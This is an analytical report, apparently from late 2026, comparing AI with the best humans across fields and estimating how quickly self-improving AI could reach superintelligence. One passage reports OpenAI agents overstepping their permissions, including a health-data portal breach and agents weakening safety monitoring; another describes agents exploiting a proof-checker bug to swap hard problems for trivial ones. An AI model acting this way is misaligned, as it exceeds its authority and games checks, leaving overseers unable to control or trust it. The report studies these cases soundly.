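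Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that Claude's discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work there, which his team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, but suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told *The New York Times* that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists can't see them. Because a human team had already made much the same discovery, the case shows AI working at the level of good specialists, but much faster, rather than doing something the best biologists could not.

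### How people try to measure practical wisdom

Practical wisdom is the ability to judge what matters in a situation and act well when the outcome is uncertain. It depends partly on knowledge, but a person can give excellent advice about money or marriage and still ruin their own finances or marriage.

Psychologists have mostly measured the advice. In a method that Paul Baltes and Ursula Staudinger (2000) describe in *Wisdom*, people think aloud about a dilemma, such as a 15-year-old girl who wants to get married right away. Trained raters score what they say on five criteria:

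- knowledge of facts about life
- knowledge of how to deal with its problems
- attention to a person's age and circumstances
- tolerance of different values
- awareness of uncertainty

Someone who answers that it is simply wrong for a girl to marry at 15 gets a low score, while someone who asks whether she is terminally ill or lives in a culture where this is normal gets a higher one.

This is a reasonable way to compare people, but a weak way to compare them with AI. A language model has been trained on a lot of text about these criteria and can easily mention them all. When a person considers the girl's culture without being told to, that is some evidence that they would do the same in real decisions. Nobody knows how closely a model's answers here are connected to its real decisions. Three other kinds of evidence allow a closer comparison with the best humans: advice compared with an expert's,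 forecasts, and long projects in which mistakes have consequences.

### Moral advice

*AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared moral advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in *The New York Times* as "The Ethicist". GPT-4o answered 50 of these dilemmas, and Americans rated its advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his.

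GPT-4o came out in 2024, and later models probably write better advice. But the word "perceived" in the title matters, because the raters were members of the public who read a dilemma and two answers. They could tell which answer seemed more thoughtful, but not which would have turned out better for the person who asked. Readers may well prefer a smooth, balanced answer to a riskier one that is right.

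METR found in 2026 that models grade philosophical arguments worse than people do. Grading arguments is a different skill from writing advice, but one would expect a wise adviser to recognize a bad argument. AI may therefore be better at producing answers that sound wise than at judging whether an answer is wise.

### Forecasts

Forecasting tests judgment under uncertainty against a definite result. The usual measure is the Brier score,

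$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability a forecaster gave to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

In October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 on the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench, where lower scores are better, and the best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. This gap is about the same as that between a forecaster who is 91 percent sure of every answer and right 91 percent of the time, and one who is 89 percent sure and right 89 percent of the time. The benchmark's trend had AI matching superforecasters around late 2026. Even if AI has caught up since, that would put it level with the best human forecasters but not make it much better than them.

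Forecasts with good scores can also contain errors that matter in practice. Mowshowitz describes a case in which someone asked Claude how likely a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was within a 40-day window. Claude put it at 0.05 percent and considered anything above 0.5 percent badly miscalibrated. The proof appeared. The Brier score for that one question is 0.999 with the lower figure and 0.990 with the higher, so the measure hardly distinguishes between them. The tenfold difference in probability would matter a great deal to someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a rare disaster.

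Human forecasters missed the proof too, so this isn't evidence that people are wiser. But Mowshowitz thinks Claude's biggest mistake was failing to ask why anyone would pose the question just then. A shrewd person might have guessed that something had already happened.

### Long projects

Running a business for months takes many small judgments, and early mistakes make later ones worse. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested language models on running a simulated vending machine, starting with $500. They had to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, but its worst run ended below $500. The human baseline was one person with no special experience, who played once for five hours and finished with $844.

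In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic tried the same thing with a real shop, which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost and let customers talk it into discounts. A competent shopkeeper would have done better. These models are now several generations old, so their results mainly show what kind of mistake to look for.

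The long projects AI completed in 2026 are far more impressive, but the best examples come from software. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI translated Bun, a programming tool of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. A team of excellent programmers would have needed much longer. But the new program had to do what the old one did, which gave the AI a clear target that a founder lacks when deciding whether a company should exist at all.

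Acting well also includes knowing what one is allowed to do. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to *Fortune*. *Information Age* reported that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian health-data portal in June. ABC News described two more cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring.

These cases don't show how often AI agents overstep, because the agents also completed a very large number of tasks without trouble. Human employees overstep too, but the best professionals very rarely make this kind of mistake, and they are the standard in Bostrom's definition. On the evidence of 2026, AI is not ahead of the best humans in practical wisdom, though it may well be ahead of the average adult in written advice and forecasting.

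### Persuasion

Researchers have tested persuasion better than any other social skill, because they can ask people what they think before and after a conversation. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate an assigned side of a question online for about ten minutes, against either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent also received some facts about the person, such as their age, education and political leaning.

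With those facts, GPT-4 raised the odds that people would move toward its side by 81.2 percent compared with a human opponent. If the two had been equally persuasive, each would have come out ahead in half of the debates that had a winner. An increase in the odds from 1 to 1.812 gives GPT-4

$$\frac{1.812}{1 + 1.812} = 64.4 \text{ percent}$$

of them. Without the facts it did about as well as people, and people did no better when they had the facts themselves. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 26 to 161 percent. The human opponents were ordinary participants with little reason to try hard.

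*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people earned a bonus if they could talk someone into a particular answer in a quiz. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded more often than these paid persuaders, by 7.6 percentage points. It was more persuasive than they were whether the answer it argued for was right or wrong.

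Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing AI against the best human persuaders, in *Comparing the Persuasiveness of Role-Playing Large Language Models and Human Experts on Polarized U.S. Political Issues*. They showed 4,955 people political messages written by GPT-4 or by persuasion experts. GPT-4 did about as well as the experts, and better on some issues. These were single written messages, so the experts could not listen, adapt or build trust, which are much of a great campaigner's or salesperson's skill.

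All three experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and the AI of late 2026 can probably do better. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that special training made models up to 51 percent more persuasive in conversations with almost 77,000 people in Britain. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. False claims may do the persuader no harm in a ten-minute conversation with a stranger, but in a marriage or a long business partnership the other person would find out.

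### Emotional intelligence

*Large Language Models Are Proficient in Solving and Creating Emotional Intelligence Tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports that six language models averaged 81 percent on five standard tests, on which people had averaged 56 percent. A typical question describes a situation at work, such as a colleague taking credit for an employee's idea, and asks what the employee probably feels or should do.

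The 56 percent is an average for the ordinary people on whom psychologists originally tried out the tests, so it doesn't show how well the best humans would do. If the most perceptive tenth of them scored above 85 percent, the models were behind the best humans. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, and a score of 81 percent leaves little room for later ones to show a large lead.

These tests also leave out most of what makes emotions hard to deal with. Their written descriptions already contain the relevant facts, whereas a good manager has to notice that someone has gone quiet in meetings. The test-taker has nothing at stake and doesn't have to stay calm while an angry person shouts. High scores show that AI knows what an emotionally intelligent person would do, which is necessary but probably easier than doing it.

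### Negotiation

The strongest live test of AI negotiation so far is from 2022. It used the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players make private agreements that they are free to break. *Human-Level Play in the Game of Diplomacy* (2022) reports that Meta's program Cicero played 40 online games against 82 people. Cicero scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10 percent of those who played more than one game.

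Part of that success came from good tactics rather than good diplomacy. Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran two dozen more games and analyzed the messages. Cicero was better than its opponents at tactics, but the humans were better at deceiving and persuading. Success in a game that requires several skills can therefore overstate a player's social skill.

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) invited people to write instructions for general language models acting as negotiators, then ran more than 180,000 negotiations between the models. Warm negotiators, who asked questions and showed appreciation, reached more agreements. Because both sides were AI, this shows which style works best for AI, but not whether AI can beat a skilled human. Neither study tested anything close to negotiating a peace treaty or a merger, where the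 parties have histories, know things they won't write down, and have to live with the agreement afterwards.

### Relationships and leadership

Most of these trials last minutes, but the most important uses of social skill take years. One of the longer trials tested Therabot, a chatbot for people with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) followed 210 adults, about half of whom used Therabot for four weeks. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by 51 percent on average, much more than among people on a waiting list. Users also reported a bond with the chatbot about as strong as the one patients report with human therapists. But the trial compared Therabot with no treatment, so it can't show whether the chatbot is better than an average therapist, let alone an outstanding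 one.

Leadership is harder still. A good leader gets people to make sacrifices, settles conflicts between them and takes the blame when something goes wrong. None of the trials above measures any of this. People follow a leader partly because of what the leader has done and has to lose, and it is unclear what would replace this for a machine, even if leaders work mostly through words, which AI is very good with.

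People also react to knowing that they are dealing with a machine. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact*, found that messages from AI made people feel more heard than messages from other people did, but that the effect shrank when they learned that AI had written them. Whether this should count against AI depends on what social skill means. If it means understanding people and finding the right words, counting their reaction against AI is unfair, much as it would be unfair to call a foreign diplomat unskilled because the public distrusts foreigners. If it means getting results with people, a superintelligence would have to overcome their distrust. Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, which fits the second meaning somewhat better.

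### Field by field

| Field | Best evidence | Human comparator | Are the best humans beaten? | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving stated theorems | Riemann hypothesis, Unique Games Conjecture, VP ≠ VNP | everyone who had worked on them | Yes, by a wide margin | share of attempts that fail; results without human guidance |
| Explaining mathematics | OpenAI's papers of October 2026 | normal standards for a research paper | No | AI that makes a serious effort to explain |
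| Choosing scientific questions | METR's task of designing new AI tests | METR's staff, who judged the designs | No | questions in mathematics and natural science |
| Calculations in physics | 49 of 50 correct | solutions by physicists | Probably; clearly on speed and cost | turning a vague problem into a calculation |
| Discovery in biology | enzyme system similar to CRISPR | a specialist team with much the same finding | No, except in speed | what the system does; work that needs long experiments |
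| Moral advice | GPT-4o's answers to 50 dilemmas | a leading philosopher, with the public as judges | Not shown | whether the advice turns out well |
| Forecasting | ForecastBench, October 2025 | superforecasters | Not then; perhaps level by the end of 2026 | rare events and questions without clear answers |
| Long projects | translation of Bun in under two weeks | no direct one | In some software, probably | running an organization for years |
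| Persuasion | controlled trials with models from 2023 and 2024 | paid volunteers; experts in one trial | Level with experts in short written messages | experts in live conversation; effects over years |
| Understanding emotions | 81 percent on five tests | average people, at 56 percent | Not shown | the most perceptive people; real situations |
| Negotiation | Cicero's 40 games of Diplomacy | online players | No, only most of them | professional negotiators with real stakes |
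| Relationships and leadership | four-week trial of Therabot | people on a waiting list | Not shown | nearly everything |

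## How long the step from human level to superintelligence would take

The 1997 forecast depends on a short step from human-level AI to superintelligence. If human-level AI arrived in 2030 and superintelligence took another forty years, the forecast could be right about computers, brains and people's motives and still miss its 2033 date by decades. Bostrom predicted that the step would be short but didn't say how many years it would take. Estimates now range from under a year to several decades, mostly because people disagree about whether progress will keep speeding up once AI improves AI, or whether good ideas will run out.

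### Four reasons from 1997

Faster chips would speed up a human-level AI even if nobody improved its software. If processor speed doubles every 18 months, the same program thinks ten times as fast after five years and a thousand times as fast after fifteen. Bostrom calls this "weak superintelligence". At a thousand times normal speed, the AI could do a year's thinking in about nine hours, but it would reach no insight that a person with enough time couldn't. How much a single AI speeds up also depends on how chips improve. Bostrom noted in 2000 that IBM's Blue Gene would get its power from many processors working at once, rather than from much faster ones. Extra processors can run more copies of an AI, but they speed up a single copy only if its work can be divided among them.

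AIs can also copy skills. When one AI masters a field, others can take over its connection strengths and match it at once. This spreads the best existing skill quickly but doesn't improve on it. What it can do is create an enormous workforce. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how large. OpenAI's computers can generate about $10^{13}$ tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, and a model uses about 500,000 tokens on research tasks it has up to eight hours to finish. If that equals one researcher's working day, OpenAI could run

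$$\frac{10^{13}}{5 \times 10^{5}} = 2 \times 10^{7}$$

AI researchers, or 20 million. The true number could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert costs no more to run than today's models.

Bostrom expected funding to rise as well, because each improvement becomes more valuable near human level. But investment rose before AI reached that point. According to Chan and colleagues, AI companies already spend a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program did together, so there is probably less room for a further surge than there seemed to be in 1997.

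The remaining reason is that AIs would help build better AIs, a process called recursive self-improvement. Of the four reasons, only this one leads directly to better thinking, or what Bostrom calls strong superintelligence. How long the step takes therefore depends mainly on how well recursive self-improvement works.

### When self-improvement speeds up and when it fades

Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of computers. When it doubles the efficiency of the software, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. The larger workforce can do more research, but the remaining improvements are harder to find. Let $r$ be the number of doublings in software efficiency that each doubling of research input yields. Progress speeds up if $r$ is above 1, because the workforce grows fast enough to make up for the harder problems, and slows down if $r$ is below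 1.

Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}, \qquad r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

Here $A$ is software quality and $E$ is the amount of research labor. $\lambda$ describes how much extra labor speeds up research, and $\beta$ describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Under full automation, $E$ grows in proportion to $A$, so each doubling of $A$ multiplies the pace of progress by $2^{\lambda - \beta}$.

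Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated these numbers from the history of three areas of AI research. On average, $\lambda$ was 1.40 and $\beta$ was 1.01, so $r$ is about 1.4 and each doubling takes only 76 percent as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, roughly the recent rate for software. The table shows their case beside two others with the same $\lambda$ and a higher $\beta$. If $\beta$ is 2.0, $r$ is 0.7 and each doubling takes 52 percent longer than the one before.

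| Doublings | Total gain in efficiency | Time if $r = 1.4$ | Time if $r = 1$ | Time if $r = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 3 | 8 times | 11 months | 13.5 months | 22 months |
| 5 | 32 times | 14 months | 22.5 months | 5 years |
| 7 | 128 times | 16 months | 31.5 months | 13 years |
| 9 | 512 times | 17 months | 40.5 months | 30 years |

In the fast case, progress after 17 months is more than ten times as fast as at the start. In the slow case, the ninth doubling alone takes over ten years.

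Nobody knows how many doublings separate human-level AI from superintelligence. In the slow case the number matters a lot, because five doublings take five years and nine take thirty. In the fast case it hardly matters, because five take 14 months, nine take 17, and an infinite number would take 19. The last figure is absurd, and Chan and colleagues accept that the equation breaks down at such extremes, since researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and there is a limit to how fast hardware can run. Even so, the step would be short in the fast case if the equation held for as many doublings as the step requires.

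A harder problem is that the doublings may not make the systems smarter. Software that is 512 times as efficient could run 512 times as many researchers of the same quality, but a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. Some of the gains would have to go into smarter systems instead, and nobody has a good way to convert between gains in number and gains in intelligence.

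The value of $r$ is also uncertain. The central estimates for the three areas run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90 percent ranges are about 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so two of them include values below 1, at which progress fades. Ho and Whitfill measured research labor by counting published authors, which could push the estimates either way. Computing power also grew very quickly in the years they studied, so some of the progress they attribute to ideas may have come from bigger computers, in which case the true $r$ is lower. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, which would raise it. The evidence favors a value above 1, but not strongly enough to rely on.

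### Davidson's estimates

In the 2023 report *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson, now a researcher at Forethought, gave a best guess of less than a year from AGI to superintelligence, unless people choose to go slower. He expected the stage before AGI to take much longer. He gave a 10 percent chance that AI would go from being able to automate 20 percent of AI research and development to 100 percent within a year, a 30 percent chance within three years and a 70 percent chance within ten.

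These odds rested on a guess that training AGI would take $10^{36}$ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Davidson also calculated that if training took only $10^{31}$ FLOP, AI would have a 40 percent chance of going from automating 20 percent of the economy's cognitive work to all of it within a year. The lower requirement looks more plausible today. If algorithms have improved threefold each year, training GPT-6 Astra with 2020 methods would have taken roughly $7 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP. AI of about that level already does a substantial part of the research at leading companies, so it would be surprising if automating the rest took a million times as much computation.

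His newer and simpler calculation, the toy model that Lifland and colleagues included in their November forecast, puts superintelligence about a year away. That year starts in November 2026 and includes the time until AI can take over AI research, so the step from there to superintelligence would take less than a year. But the model assumes that better software alone can keep progress accelerating, which is the point in dispute.

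After METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had doubled, Davidson moved strongly toward earlier dates for full automation but only moderately toward an intelligence explosion. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026) explains that the question is whether the loop in which better AI does more research and so produces better AI would speed up with computing power held fixed. Anthropic's computing power was growing throughout the period METR studied, so the doubled pace does not directly test this. Davidson also co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, so its result of 17 months is not an independent check on his own estimate.

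### Thorstad's objection that research gets harder

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field matures, so a self-improving AI would gain less and less from the same effort. Genewein and colleagues cite him for the point that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises as the quantity grows, as in the fast case above.

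The best-known evidence comes from computer chips. Keeping up Moore's law takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s, so each researcher now contributes far less to the pace. But this example doesn't show that $r$ is below 1. An 18-fold increase is 4.2 doublings of research input. If chips doubled in density every two years for forty years, that makes 20 doublings of output, and

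$$r \approx \frac{20}{4.2} \approx 4.8.$$

Research on chips became much harder, but each doubling of effort still yielded nearly five doublings of the result. This rough figure overstates what AI researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of computers, because the effort behind Moore's law included better equipment as well as more people. The figure still shows that automation could speed up progress even as research gets harder.

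AI would also make it faster to add researchers. Training 18 times as many people takes decades, but Genewein and colleagues point out that a company could run about 20 times as many copies of an AI researcher within hours by taking computers away from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones.

Thorstad's objection is stronger against the claim that the acceleration would be sustained. For the pace to rise tenfold, $r$ has to stay well above 1 for eight or nine doublings, and it must eventually fall below 1 because physics limits how efficient any computer can be. At a threefold gain each year, the efficiency of algorithms has doubled about 16 times in the past decade without obviously nearing a limit, so nine more doublings would not be unprecedented. But people achieved those gains with rapidly growing computing power, which a software-only explosion would not have.

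The case for a quick step seems weakest when it comes to computing power for experiments, which copies of an AI researcher would have to share. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data available that software alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow as fast as the largest training runs to be informative. More efficient algorithms wouldn't remove the problem, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for training runs in the same proportion. Some important inventions seem to need large experiments. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Davidson and his colleague James Tillman discuss the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, whose advantages appear mainly at large scale. An AI confined to small experiments might have tested it and abandoned it. But researchers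 can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and millions of AI researchers might learn to do this better.

### Four pathways and what could slow them

Genewein and colleagues describe self-improving software as one of multiple pathways from AGI to superintelligence. They expect progress on several at once, with gains on one helping the others.

| Pathway | How it could work | What could slow it | What could help |
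|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | larger models, more computing power and more data | too little good text; limits on money, energy and the speed of memory | data from simulations and from AI's own attempts; income from AI |
| New paradigms | a new design overcomes the limits of today's networks | nobody can predict when someone will find it | AI below human level can already assist the search |
| Collectives | millions of human-level AIs work together like a company or a market | copies of one program may gain little from teamwork; errors can spread between them | fast communication; specialization |
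| Recursive improvement | AI builds better AI, produces better training data or organizes itself better | harder research, slow experiments, and a lack of tests for superhuman ability | better choice of experiments; AI that writes and runs the tests |

A collective of AIs could reach superintelligence even if no single AI gets much smarter. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level AIs, each running far faster than a person, would not amount to superintelligence. This is reasonable under their definition, which compares an AI with large groups of experts. Bostrom's 1997 definition is harder for a collective to meet, because a crowd of average minds might still lack the ideas of one great scientist.

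Data could hold back both scaling and recursive improvement. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. Reinforcement learning avoids this limit in mathematics, programming and much of AI research, where a computer can check the results, but in biology an AI may have to wait for cells to grow before it can check them.

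Some delays don't depend on intelligence. Training a leading model can take three months or more. In the fast case above, the third doubling takes only 2.6 months, so from then on the software would improve faster than anyone could train a new model from scratch. Companies could keep improving the same model instead, or use better algorithms to shorten the training, but no one knows how much either would help. New chips take even longer, because people have to build factories. Experiments on living things, economies and societies have to run in real time, because no simulation is precise enough to replace them. These delays matter more for superintelligence than for better AI researchers, because a superintelligence has to lead in practically every field, including those that depend on slow experiments.

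Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, proposes a deeper limit, the "abstraction barrier". Current models learn mostly from text, in which people have already divided the world into useful concepts. He doubts that a model trained only on science from before Newton could have reasoned its way to general relativity, because it would have lacked calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. If he is right, AI would have to form new concepts from raw observation and check them against the world, which would slow progress to the speed of experimental science. The proofs of 2026 are evidence against a strong version of this claim, since at least one of them introduced a construction that specialists found completely new. They are weaker evidence about physics, where a new concept also has to fit the facts.

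Recursive improvement also needs a way to tell whether a new system is really better. People can't easily grade work that surpasses their own, and AI under pressure to score well will find the flaws in an automatic test. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. If a company relied on such a checker to choose which model to build on, its models' scores could soar without the models getting any better at mathematics.

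Governments or companies could also deliberately slow development. Genewein and colleagues think accidents or public anger could lead them to do so, though commercial and military competition would discourage a slowdown. None of the mathematical models above includes this possibility.

### How much AI research AI already does

Researchers can now observe the early part of the feedback loop. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Chan and colleagues describe this figure as the share of work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

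Having a model judge who led each project lets Anthropic classify far more work than people could read, but it is unclear how accurate those judgments are. The rater might also share the blind spots of the model that did the work. The rise over six months is more convincing than the level, because a rater that always gave Claude too much credit would inflate the figures for both months and would not by itself explain an increase of more than 25-fold.

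Leading a share of the work is different from speeding it up. If AI did a fraction $f$ of a fixed set of tasks in no time at all, and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go

$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

times as fast. For 26 percent this is only 1.35. At 90 percent it is 10, and at 99 percent it is 100, so the last few tasks make most of the difference. This is why tasks that are hard to automate could hold up the whole process. For the 12-fold speedup that Anthropic's staff report to fit with the 26 percent, AI would have to help people do the other 74 percent about nine times as fast. That is possible, since Claude assists with much of the work it doesn't lead, but it is a lot to ask of assistance alone.

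The share of code that AI writes is a poorer guide. At Anthropic, that share rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026, three months before Claude led a quarter of the research, but people were still deciding what most of the code was for. AI has started to help with these decisions too. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI was better than experts, in some situations, at predicting which research ideas would succeed. But they also report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

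The projected date depends heavily on the curve used to extend the trend. Chan and colleagues put the share at 1 percent in March. If it keeps rising by five percentage points a month, it will reach 90 percent around September 2027. If the *odds* keep growing at the same rate, as they often do when a new technology replaces an old one, it will reach 90 percent in January 2027. The remaining tasks are probably harder than the ones AI took over first, which is a reason to doubt the earlier date.

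### What experts expected of the step

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013, when AI did hardly any AI research. They asked respondents to assume that AI had matched typical humans in most professions, then estimate how likely it was to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within thirty years. Only 31 percent of the people they contacted replied.

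| Group | Within 2 years (median) | Within 30 years (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10% | 75% |
| People at conferences on AGI | 15% | 90% |
| The most cited AI authors | 5% | 50% |

Few respondents expected an explosion. Their answers are close to what one would get by assuming the same chance every year. If that chance is $p$, the probability of arrival within $t$ years is

$$1 - (1-p)^t.$$

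A 75 percent chance over thirty years implies a yearly chance $p$ of about 4.5 percent, which gives a 9 percent chance within two years. The median answer for two years was 10 percent. The same calculation gives 14 percent for the conference group, who answered 15 percent, and 4.5 percent for the most cited authors, who answered 5 percent.

Someone who believed in the feedback loop should have answered differently. In that model, the step takes a year or two if $r is well above 1, and may take decades if $r$ is below 1. Anyone who thought these two cases equally likely would put the chance of the step happening within two years at nearly 50 percent. The respondents may have considered the loop and rejected it, but their answers suggest that most had no particular mechanism in mind. In the larger survey of 2023, after a decade of rapid progress, the median answer for two years was still 10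 percent. Neither survey is much evidence about how long the step would take.

### Whether there is a moment to count from

All these estimates need a defined starting point. Müller and Bostrom avoided the phrase "human-level intelligence" as too elusive and specified a *typical* human instead. One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom later admitted that they should have explained what they meant by "most" professions.

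The uneven abilities of today's AI make the problem worse. In mathematics, AI went from gold-medal standard at a contest for school students in 2025 to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, so that part of the climb took less than two years. In leadership, nobody has shown that it matches an average manager. An invented example shows how much the starting point matters:

| Field | AI matches a typical human | AI is far ahead of the best humans |
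|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2023 | 2026 |
| Programming | 2024 | 2028 |
| Leadership | 2030 | 2035 |

Superintelligence arrives in 2035, when AI pulls far ahead in the last field. The step from human level takes eleven years if human level means matching a typical person in most fields, which AI does in 2024. It takes five years if human level means matching them in all three, which AI does in 2030. Both figures are correct for the same history. By 2030 the system has been far ahead of everyone at programming for two years, so it can help with the research that brings its leadership to the same level.

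For this reason, many forecasters now count from the point where AI can take over AI research. This starting point is more useful because the feedback loop depends on that ability and companies can measure it. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to be at least as good as the best experts in every field soon afterwards, and by 2030 at the latest. He calls this superintelligence, but it is closer to TED-AI because the AI would not have to surpass those experts.

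Patel's forecast depends on how well skill at AI research carries over to everything else. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he grants that current models lack basic learning abilities, which limits how much useful work they can do. An automated research team might find out how to give AI those abilities and could then send it to learn from managers, diplomats and doctors. The results of the AI's advice could still take years to appear.
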